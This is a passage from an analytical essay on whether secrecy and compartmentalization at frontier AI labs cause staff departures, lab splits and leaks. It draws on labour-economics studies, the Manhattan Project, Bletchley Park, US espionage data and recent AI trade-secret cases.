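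Png (2012), in *Trade Secrets, Non-Competes, and Mobility of Engineers and Scientists*, tested whether laws protecting trade secrets keep people in their jobs. He scored each state's protection from 0 to 1 and compared the scores with a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still have the same employer. His sample held about 79,000 engineers, scientists and technicians between 1994 and 2008, of whom 2.2% changed employer in an average month. California strengthened its law in 1985, raising its score by about 0.4. Png estimated that a change of that size would lower the share of people with postgraduate degrees who change employer each month by about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a sixth of the average rate in his sample. He found no significant effect on people with only a bachelor's degree or on technicians.

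That difference makes sense if the law works by restraining people who know valuable secrets. AI researchers resemble the group it affected. But the result depends largely on comparisons between states, which may differ in other ways. When Png compared each state with itself over time, the estimate for postgraduates fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Only 11 states had changed their laws during the period, so this stricter test had few changes to draw on.

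Studies of inevitable disclosure have similar findings. Png and Samila found in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility* that engineers and scientists changed jobs 15% more often where a state court had ruled against the doctrine. But it is hard to say exactly where the doctrine applies. Dogan and Slater argue that only a handful of states have really adopted it and that courts often discuss it in confusing ways. Researchers also classify some states differently. Png's table lists Florida and Massachusetts as unclear for the later years of his study, while the main study of the doctrine's effect on inventors lists them as rejecting it.

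*Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) followed about 354,000 inventors from 1976 to 2003 and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. After a court accepted inevitable disclosure, this weighted count fell by 4% to 6% per inventor. In a narrower comparison between Illinois, where PepsiCo had won, and other Midwestern states, it fell by 7%.

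Some of the fall may have come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. But Contigiani and colleagues also found that patents drew fewer citations in industries such as chemicals, where companies have less reason to switch from patents to secrecy. They think the most likely explanation is that inventors try less hard when good work can no longer win them an offer from a competitor. If so, a lab that made leaving harder might keep its researchers but get less out of them. The evidence is mixed, though, since *Intellectual property allocation and firm investments in innovation* found that high-technology industries invested and innovated more after states adopted the doctrine.

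These findings support the idea that protecting secrets from rivals can make it harder for employees to leave. But stronger trade secret laws don't stop engineers from learning what their colleagues are doing, so the findings don't show whether compartmentalization or concealment within a company would make them want to leave. Png's data also don't distinguish individuals who leave for better jobs from groups that leave together after a dispute.

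### Why California is different

Most American states enforce non-compete agreements that their courts consider reasonable. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, with narrow exceptions, and its courts also reject inevitable disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a nationwide ban on non-competes in 2023, but a federal court struck down the resulting rule in 2024, so states still differ.

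OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. A researcher there can leave for a rival immediately, provided she doesn't take or use her former employer's secrets. Labs can sue over those secrets, and courts occasionally block a hire. Png describes a dispute in 2000 in which Intel tried to stop four engineers from working on a type of networking chip for Broadcom. The judge refused to restrain three of them, but called the fourth "not trustworthy" and barred Broadcom from employing him in any capacity before the trial.

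A lab that can't use contracts to stop people from joining competitors has more reason to limit what they know when they leave. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a study of state bans on non-competes, found that workers moved more after a ban and that companies seemed to rely more on trade secrets. This reverses the critics' account, because here the freedom to leave leads to secrecy. It could explain why labs in California have both compartmentalized information and high turnover, even if compartmentalization drives nobody out.

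Google DeepMind may offer a way to separate the effect of secrecy on departures from the effect of rivals' offers. Its main office is in London, and English courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the lab was holding some departing staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. Its researchers in California work for the same leaders, presumably under similar publication rules, but can join a rival immediately. If the tighter publication rules of recent years made people want to leave, departures should have risen in both places, though probably later in London. A rise only in California would suggest that rivals' offers mattered more.

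### What scientists will pay to publish

DeepMind's embargo on papers also raises the question of how much researchers mind not publishing. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to measure this through pay. He surveyed 66 biologists who had received several job offers each, 166 in total, and compared the offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading because the best scientists tend to get offers that are both better paid and more open.

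When Stern compared offers made to the same person, employers that allowed publication offered about 25% less pay. Without that comparison, the gap disappeared. With it, the gap remained after he accounted for stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer, but it was smaller and only marginally significant when he left out academic jobs. The design is clever, but more than 90% of the offers allowed publication. The estimate therefore depends on perhaps a dozen that did not, and a few unusual offers could have changed the result.

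A larger survey later found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to weigh publishing against pay. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any salary. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up without extra pay.

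A lab such as Safe Superintelligence can therefore recruit people who don't mind its secrecy, but they may not be the people it most wants. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need in jobs with different publishing rules, and the more able scientists wanted more money to accept limits on publishing. Frontier labs can probably afford this, since a premium of a quarter is small when rivals offer researchers many times an ordinary scientist's salary.

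A lab that becomes secretive later has a harder problem because it has already hired people who chose it partly for its openness. DeepMind spent more than a decade attracting scientists who wanted to publish and then made publishing harder, which in Stern's terms resembles a pay cut. His estimate doesn't show how large the cut is, because he compared permission to publish with a ban, and DeepMind's rule is partly a delay. He also studied the jobs people were offered, not whether they resigned when the terms changed.

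Some scientists may also want to publish for the sake of their careers rather than out of a love of open science. Sauermann and Roach point out that some may accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish, because their papers will help them get a better job later. Letting these scientists publish may help them leave, so openness could make individual defections more common even while it keeps staff content.

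### From distrust to resignation

Psychologists have studied more directly how employees respond when managers don't explain themselves. They use the term "informational justice" for whether people think they get honest and adequate explanations for decisions. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 183 studies of fairness at work, Jason Colquitt and colleagues found that employees who rated their managers' explanations highly also tended to trust those managers more. The link was weaker with withdrawal, which includes absence, quitting and thoughts of quitting.

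A second meta-analysis, by Kurt Dirks and Donald Ferrin in 2002, found a correlation of about −0.4 between trust in leaders and the intention to quit. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one can be predicted exactly from the other.) But people don't always act on their intentions. A 2000 meta-analysis by Rodger Griffeth and colleagues found a correlation of just under 0.4 between intending to quit and quitting. If distrust led to resignations only through such intentions, the correlation between trust and quitting would be the product of the two figures, or about −0.15. A correlation of that size could still matter in a large company, but it would be hard to detect in a lab with a few dozen senior researchers.

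These figures support two steps in the critics' argument, that poor explanations lead to distrust and that distrust makes employees want to leave. But most of the studies are surveys of ordinary workplaces, where unhappy employees may rate their managers badly on everything, including honesty. They also measure whether employees feel well informed, not how much their employer keeps secret. An engineer at OpenAI may feel fairly treated if the company tells her plainly that she can't see a project and why, while someone at a company with no formal secrecy may feel that her manager never tells her anything.

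### Apple

Apple is probably the best example of a company that combines strict secrecy with unity. Adam Lashinsky's book *Inside Apple* (2012) describes how the company puts up new walls and locked doors when a sensitive project begins. Staff may discuss the project only with colleagues who have been "disclosed" on it, much as OpenAI staff must be "read into" a tent. Apple has worked this way for decades without splitting into hostile factions.

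Apple's most famous split came before its strict secrecy. Steve Jobs left in 1985, after losing a struggle with the chief executive, John Sculley, and took five employees with him to found the computer company NeXT. Apple leaked freely in those years. Jobs imposed much tighter secrecy after he returned in 1997, which is the opposite of the order the critics' account predicts. People have since left to found companies, including three senior chip engineers who started Nuvia in 2019 to design processors for servers, which Apple did not sell. Apple sued one of them, Gerard Williams, but later dropped the case. Nuvia looks much like the spinoffs in Klepper and Thompson's tables, in which engineers left to build something their employer wasn't making.

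Secrecy seems to have made it harder for Apple to hire AI researchers. For years Apple did not let its AI researchers publish, and outside academics blamed this for its hiring trouble. In late 2016 Apple told its researchers they could publish. A count of departures would not have shown this harm, because it involved people who never joined.

Apple is only one company, so it can't settle the question, and its pay and success would have kept many people there under almost any rules. Its secrecy is also easier to tolerate than an AI lab's. An engineer working on a secret phone will usually see it on sale within a few years, and she has little reason to fear that her colleagues' secret projects could hurt anyone. A researcher at a frontier lab may never be able to discuss her best work, and she may suspect that a project hidden from her is dangerous.

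## Did compartmentalization divide classified programmes?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, had far more reason to fear their colleagues' secret projects than Apple's engineers do. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army from September 1942, imposed much stricter compartments than OpenAI's tents on a workforce that peaked at about 125,000. If compartments were enough to split an organization, the Manhattan Project should have split.

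Most of the work took place at four sites. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, developed reactors for making plutonium. Plants at Hanford in Washington State produced the plutonium, and others at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the explosive form of uranium. Los Alamos, a laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

### How Groves divided the work

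At Groves's sites, the colour of a badge showed its wearer's clearance (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Security and Secrecy*). Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue and learned only about their own tasks. Leading scientists wore white and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, guesses that perhaps 1% of employees knew this before the bombing of Hiroshima (Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*). Even as the bomb neared completion, only seven members of Congress officially knew about it. Shapin writes that the project's leaders feared losing their funding if more politicians found out, so the secrecy was meant to keep the project from Congress as well as from enemies.

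The rules also kept many elite scientists from learning about one another's work. The scientists were civilians used to talking fairly openly, and they objected. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Groves that the laboratory would make technical progress only if its scientists could talk freely across specialities.

Oppenheimer was in a good position to bargain because Groves needed people who could refuse to come. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Groves planned to put the scientists in uniform but backed down when many of those Oppenheimer was recruiting objected. In return, Oppenheimer accepted that free discussion inside the laboratory would require tight controls around it. The Army fenced the site, censored the mail and for a time let residents leave the area only in emergencies.

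By June 1943, anyone at Los Alamos could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed both.

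Los Alamos therefore combined strict secrecy towards outsiders with fairly weak compartments inside, at least among scientists. On Simmel's reasoning, that should produce solidarity, and the Department of Energy describes the colloquium as an integrating force. But the scientists also had a shared enemy and an urgent problem to solve, so it's hard to say how much the openness contributed to any solidarity. The openness also had a drawback, because two of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

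### What the compartments cost

The project's best-known critic of compartmentalization was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Met Lab who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He objected to rules that stopped scientists on the same side from sharing information, but he supported some secrecy. In 1939 he had urged physicists in New York and Paris not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb, as the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* describes.

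In December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. According to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he said American scientists should have realized by the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb, but none of them was allowed to see enough of the evidence to work this out. British scientists did work it out, and they told the American government in the middle of 1941.

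This example accounts for only about half of the 18 months. It also predates Groves's leadership, although an American research committee had already adopted strict compartments in 1940. The British were also less open than Szilard implied. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working on the bomb in Liverpool, did not know that the committee overseeing the British research existed, because he was not a British citizen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Szilard had personal reasons to resent Groves, who drafted a letter in 1942 proposing to intern him as an enemy alien and kept him under surveillance throughout the war. Szilard's claim that secrecy slowed the work is plausible, but the figure of 18 months is a guess.

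In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls taking over a computing group at Los Alamos. The Army had chosen young soldiers with engineering ability and had them punch numbers into IBM machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work. The soldiers began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods, and they completed nine problems in the next three months.

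Feynman attributed all of the change to telling the soldiers what the work was for. But the group also had a new supervisor, after the previous one became absorbed in printing unneeded tables, and it had begun running two or three problems through the machines at once. The soldiers thought of some of these improvements themselves, and knowing the purpose may have helped them do so, so the causes can't be separated. Feynman was also describing his own success, decades later. If his story is right, not knowing the purpose made the soldiers slow and bored, but they couldn't resign over it because they were in the Army.

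Feynman also described compartmentalization endangering people. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. They intended to handle purified uranium the same way. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, but didn't know that a far smaller amount in water could start a chain reaction and kill people with radiation. When Feynman went to Oak Ridge to correct this, an officer told him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. He replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and a colonel let him explain. The engineers then began redesigning the plant.

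### Why workers left

The Manhattan Project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 people left, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many left because their part of the work was finished, but others resigned or lost their jobs throughout the war.

| Workforce | Average monthly turnover | Resignations for each dismissal |
|---|---|---|
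| Hanford construction | 20% | 3 |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 2 |
| Oak Ridge operations | 6.6% | 1.3 |

A postwar Army report listed why construction workers at Hanford resigned. Illness accounted for 26% of resignations, a move elsewhere for 19%, another job for 14%, and working conditions and illness in the family for 13% each. Living conditions, military service and wages accounted for the rest. The list did not include secrecy, and the percentages add up to 100, so there was no "other" category that could have covered it. However, workers may not have told an Army clerk that they resented the secrecy, and some may have counted it among their working conditions.

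The turnover figures from Oak Ridge offer a better test. Few of the construction workers or plant operators knew what the plants were for, yet construction workers left about two and a half times as fast as operators, so secrecy can't explain the difference. The operators' rate was also ordinary for the time, since American factories were losing roughly 7% of their workers a month in 1943 and 1944.

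Secrecy indirectly drove some people out. Groves's officials chose remote sites partly for security, and the isolation made life there hard. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at Hanford, remembered loneliness, heavy drinking and barbed wire that sometimes separated husbands from wives. People could leave because of these conditions without distrusting anyone.

### Dissent among the scientists

The scientists' most serious disagreement was about using the bomb. By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and the Met Lab had finished most of its part of the project, which gave its staff time to think about what came next. In June seven of them, including Szilard, signed the Franck Report, which argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited area would make an arms race inevitable. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer,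 rejected a demonstration. They knew far more than most of their colleagues, so their disagreement with the Met Lab group was partly one of judgement. But Oppenheimer later admitted that they had known very little about the military situation in Japan.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, arguing that the United States could not justify atomic attacks unless it had first published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Szilard and 69 others from Chicago signed the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts another 67 people who signed a petition at Oak Ridge.

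*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts how secrecy hampered Szilard's petition at every stage. Compartmentalization limited who could sign it, because most employees did not know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the military stopped people from circulating it on the grounds that it revealed that a usable weapon existed. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos but did not, and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. Groves insisted that Szilard send the petition through official channels, so it went to the Met Lab's head, Arthur Compton, then to Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

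On Hirschman's account, people who can't make themselves heard should become more likely to leave. Szilard had complained for years without success, but he stayed at the Met Lab until the end of the war. He does not seem to have leaked either. In July 1945 Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, hoping for evidence against Szilard. Cherwell recalled in his reply that Szilard had complained about compartments but had also refused to answer a technical question because he now worked for the American government (Groves and Cherwell, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*).

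Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before it succeeded. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. In his essay *Rotblat Account*, he described his shock that March when Groves said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, which removed his reason for being there, and he asked to go home. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

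Rotblat left because of what he had learned, not because he was confined to a compartment. He attended the weekly colloquia, dined with Groves and discussed the danger of an arms race with the physicist Niels Bohr. He might have stayed if he had known less. The remark at dinner revealed a purpose that nobody had explained to him when he joined, so concealment may have contributed. But Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with him, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the news about Germany was decisive.

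Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Bernstein. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. This is the clearest evidence that secrecy can prevent a split, because it stopped his departure from becoming an example to others. But his silence may have made little difference, since everyone at Los Alamos knew by May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and they kept working. Rotblat's colleagues told him that they had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of them had no moral objection.

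### Why nobody founded a rival

A physicist who disagreed with Groves could not have started a competing bomb company. The project cost about $2 billion, and only a government could have paid for its plants or obtained enough uranium. No investor could have learned enough to judge a proposal, and nobody but the state would have bought the bomb. A scientist could return to a university or find other war work, but a young man who left Los Alamos risked losing his draft deferment.

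The war gave people a powerful reason to stay. More than 10,000 left in the first weeks of peace, even though most of the secrecy remained. In November 1945, a witness at the congressional hearings published as *Atomic Energy* warned that the project was losing key people every day because the government had not settled the project's future. The scientists' dissent also became public. Members of the Franck Report's committee helped to start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and other project veterans campaigned successfully against leaving atomic energy under military control. During the war, secrecy and duty had kept the scientists' disagreement from becoming organized.

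### The Livermore split

In 1952 the nuclear programme did acquire a rival laboratory. Teller had been the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, since he worked at Los Alamos during the war. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, convinced him that the United States was doing too little to build one (*A Short History of the Laboratory*, Science & Technology Review, 1998). Many of the government's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme, but Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

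Teller then quarrelled with Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Bradbury wrote a negative report on the bomb's prospects in 1950. Teller and his colleague John Wheeler responded that Los Alamos might not be able to answer all the important questions and that a second laboratory might have to take on some of the work. Bradbury suspected Teller of trying to set up a competitor. In September 1951 he chose another physicist to lead the development of the first full test device, and Teller soon left.

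Teller later recalled that Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory at Berkeley, encouraged him to argue for a second weapons laboratory and promised his support. Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the new laboratory. Many accounts emphasize Teller's briefing of the Secretary of Defense in March 1952, but Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) gives more credit to Lawrence and to David Griggs, the Air Force scientist who arranged the access Teller needed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the programme from the Army, gave in, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September.

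Secrecy doesn't appear to have caused the split. Teller knew as much about the hydrogen bomb as anyone, and he complained about the pace of the work and the people in charge, not about Bradbury withholding information. His departure fits Klepper and Thompson's model much better, because he rated his own judgement above his colleagues', had too little influence to change the strategy, and left soon after a decision that reduced his influence further.

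Secrecy may have helped him indirectly. Only people with clearance could examine his claim that Los Alamos was not up to the job, so he had to persuade a few officials rather than physicists in general. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. A more open debate might have shown how far Los Alamos's work had advanced, though the officials who wanted competition might have created a second laboratory anyway.

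Livermore is also an unusual split. Its first staff came largely from Lawrence's laboratory, so it was closer to one dissenter finding new allies than to a group leaving Los Alamos. The same government paid for both laboratories and could make them share results. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two, notes that they still developed different strategies, even with almost identical missions.

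### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, also kept its sections apart. It employed about 9,000 people by 1945. According to the historian who blogs as siginthistorian (2022), its senior security officer, Henry Hayward, warned new arrivals that "Secrets which you do not need to know are an unnecessary burden". Managers discouraged people from discussing their section's work with colleagues elsewhere in the Park.

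In siginthistorian's judgement, these rules did not suit the work. They led people to think that decrypted messages, because they needed more protection, were more valuable than other intelligence, a mistake Simmel had described.

Bletchley Park had serious quarrels but did not break up. In the winter of 1941–42, officers in Hut 3, the section that translated and distributed German army and air force messages, fought over which service should control it. The head of the secret service responded by reorganizing Bletchley and moving its director to London. There is no sign that compartmentalization caused the dispute, although it may have made it easier for people to see one another as rivals.

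Bletchley Park's codebreakers also complained more successfully than Szilard. In October 1941 Alan Turing and three colleagues, frustrated by staff shortages, bypassed their superiors and wrote to Churchill, who ordered his staff to give them what they needed. But a request for more typists was much easier for a leader to accept than Szilard's questioning of the use of a new weapon. Bletchley's unity is also weak evidence of how people would behave if they were free to leave, because its staff were working in wartime, were bound by the Official Secrets Act, and had no rival codebreaking centre in Britain to join.

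### What AI labs have in common with these programmes

Frontier AI labs share some of the conditions that made secrecy unpopular at Los Alamos. Many of their researchers come from a scientific culture in which people publish their results, and some think the technology they are building could endanger the public. Like the bomb project, the labs depend on a few experts who are hard to replace, which gives those experts some power to demand exceptions to secrecy rules, as Oppenheimer did.

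Many staff at frontier AI labs believe they are in a race against other labs or against China, which may make them more willing to accept secrecy. But the wartime emergency would end when the enemy was defeated, whereas AI researchers don't know when their race will end, so they have less reason than wartime scientists to postpone their objections until then.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, the AI labs have no monopoly on the work and much less power over their staff. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can join Anthropic or raise money for a company of her own. She can rent the expensive computer chips she needs, whereas no private founder could have rented the plants at Oak Ridge. Her old employer can't censor her letters or have her arrested for telling colleagues why she resigned. A government-run AI project, which some people have proposed, could bring back both the monopoly and the criminal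 penalties.

In these respects a frontier lab is more like Los Alamos in 1951 than in 1944. Teller had a grievance about strategy, enough knowledge to work elsewhere and a wealthy patron who wanted a competitor. Many senior AI researchers already have the knowledge and such a patron, so a dispute over strategy could be enough to make them leave, with or without secrecy.

AI staff also know much more about the purpose of their work than most of the workers at Oak Ridge, who couldn't object to the bomb before August 1945 because they didn't know they were making one. An engineer at a frontier lab knows that the company is trying to build more powerful AI, so she can disagree with that goal even if compartments hide other projects, test results and plans from her.

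## Do spies and leakers turn because of secrecy?

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, where scientists could talk to each other unusually freely. That doesn't fit the idea that compartmentalization turns people into spies, but two cases are too few to settle the question. The United States has since caught many more people giving away secrets, and researchers have studied why they did it.

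Spying, leaking and whistleblowing differ mainly in who receives the information and why the person discloses it. A spy secretly gives information to a foreign government or a competitor. A leaker usually gives it to the press, and may also be a whistleblower. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) treats leaks of classified information as espionage with a different recipient.

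A spy can sell information only if it isn't already public. A whistleblower may see the secrecy itself as the wrong she wants to expose. Only the whistleblower resembles the people in the critics' account, who turn against an organization because of what it hides.

### The motives of 209 Americans

Herbig's study is the fourth in a series from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The US Department of Defense founded PERSEREC in 1986, after discovering that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had been spying for 20 years. The study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Courts convicted most of them, but a few defected or died before trial. Researchers read published accounts of each case and judged the person's only or main motive. The last column below comes from adding up Herbig's counts.

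| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 49% |
| Divided loyalty | 22% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Other | 16% | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Divided loyalty means putting another country or cause before the United States. Herbig thinks it grew after 1990 partly because more people in sensitive jobs had ties abroad. Some of the apparent growth also comes from a change in the mix of cases, since the later ones include more offences such as illegal exports and acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

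Herbig has no separate category for grievances about secrecy. They would most likely appear under disgruntlement, which Herbig defines as feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about treatment at work. Disgruntlement was a motive for 59 people, or 28% of the total, but the main motive for only 27. Many of the 59 were presumably angry about promotions or managers, so the share who resented secrecy is probably much smaller. However, someone who objected to government secrecy on principle might not be counted as disgruntled.

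### What a list of caught spies can't show

Knowing exactly why every spy turned would not show whether secrecy makes spying more common, because we would also need to know how many people worked under strict secrecy, and how many under loose secrecy, without spying.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* reports that more than 20 million Americans have held security clearances since the Second World War, and that about one in 100,000 were known spies. Suppose half of them worked under strict compartments and half under loose ones. If compartments made no difference, each half would have produced about 105 spies. If strict compartments doubled the rate, the halves would have produced about 140 and 70, and Herbig would still have had about 210 names to study.

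The list also leaves out spies whom nobody caught. A strict agency may catch more of its spies because it watches people more closely, which would make strictness look harmful. Prosecutors' choices matter too. Herbig notes that the Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen leakers, more than all previous administrations since 1945 combined. An essay from the CIA says that leaking was not a leading threat in 2003 but has since become one, partly because communication technology has changed.

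Dario Amodei has said that a company of a thousand people who all know every secret is certain to contain a spy. At the rate of one in 100,000, such a company would have a one in a hundred chance of containing a known spy. He could still be right if most spies escape detection, or if AI labs attract many more of them than government agencies do. Labs hold secrets valuable to both companies and states, and they generally can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

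### When secrecy was the grievance

Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. He contacted Soviet intelligence in 1941, soon after joining the British bomb project and about three years before he reached Los Alamos. In his 1950 confession, he said he had completely trusted Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

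Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he approached the Soviets in late 1944. Decades later, he said he had feared what would happen if only the United States had the bomb. American officials never charged him, partly because their evidence came from decoded Soviet messages they wanted to keep secret.

Both men acted mainly from political conviction. Hall did object to keeping the design from the Soviet Union, then an ally, because the United States needed that secrecy to keep its monopoly. But neither man's complaint was that his superiors withheld information from him. More openness inside the project would have given them more information to pass on.

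Money, rather than secrecy, led the CIA officer Aldrich Ames to begin selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, and he later became one of four spies in Herbig's study to make more than a million dollars. He told an interviewer that the money mattered because it showed that he was not a failure. At his sentencing in 1994, he called American espionage a "self-serving sham" that had deceived the public. But Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and Ames had profited from espionage for nine years.

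Daniel Ellsberg's case fits the critics' account much better. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, and had worked on a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. He concluded from it that several presidents had misled the public about the war. He began copying the history in 1969 and tried to persuade senators to release it before he gave it to The New York Times, which published extracts in 1971. Ellsberg wanted to end the war as well as the deception, so secrecy was a large part of his grievance but not all of it.

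In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents that showed how widely the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records. He said that his "sole motive" was to tell the public what the government was doing in its name and against it. Herbig writes that torture and drone strikes had also offended him. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the collection was illegal, which supports his view that the agency was hiding something improper. But he took an estimated 1.7 million documents, and his critics say that the disclosures helped terrorist groups avoid surveillance. He is charged with espionage and theft but lives in Russia, so no court has tried his case.

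Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors before he leaked. The NSA said it found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. Ellsberg's approaches to senators are better documented and fit Hirschman's idea that people turn to outsiders when their complaints fail.

Ellsberg and Snowden leaked because they learned what their government was hiding from the public and turned against it, not because compartments had shut them out. Stricter compartments might have prevented both leaks, but they would have been hard to apply to Snowden because he was a systems administrator, a job that requires access to many compartments to keep the computers running.

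The seven leakers in Herbig's dataset had more varied motives. Five objected to something the government was doing. One was Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer who sent a legal rights group the names of Guantanamo Bay detainees, which the government was refusing to release. Secrecy was clearly part of his grievance. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, was more concerned with policy. He gave classified information to two lobbyists, hoping they would push the White House towards a tougher line on Iran. He also asked one of them to help him get a White House job.

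Herbig lists the leakers Stephen Kim and Donald Sachtleben as enjoying the role of expert, but doesn't list either as objecting to a policy. Kim, who studied North Korea's nuclear programme, told the FBI that he might have accidentally confirmed something to a reporter, and described the appeal of someone who "values my views". This supports Simmel's suggestion that people enjoy a secret most when they reveal it.

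Too much secrecy can also encourage leaks from people who have no particular grievance. In the 1971 Supreme Court case over Ellsberg's documents, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless and cynical people stop taking the rules seriously. If an AI lab marks trivial information confidential, its staff may take less care with its training methods.

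### Thefts and alleged thefts at AI companies

The clearest case of AI espionage so far had little to do with distrust. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages of confidential information to benefit China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he wanted to use documents on AI chip technology to build a startup there. Officials called the case the first successful prosecution over Chinese theft of AI technology (Washington Times, 2026).

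Prosecutors say ambition and money motivated Ding, who was both taking Google's secrets and preparing a new company. The critics usually attribute both kinds of exit to distrust. Google's secrecy made the documents valuable, but prosecutors don't suggest that it also gave him a grievance.

An intrusion at OpenAI in 2023 shows a different connection between secrecy and distrust. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details about its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The Times did not name the hacker.

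Because OpenAI told its staff and board, the silence was external confidentiality, not concealment as defined here. It still caused unease, and some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. One of them warned the board that security was too weak. OpenAI later dismissed him in a dispute over sharing information outside the company. He distrusted the company partly because it protected its secrets badly, so a lab can lose its staff's confidence through weak security as well as through too much secrecy.

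Elon Musk's xAI sued its competitor OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for jobs there. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two of them of stealing code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported that she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used any stolen secrets at OpenAI.

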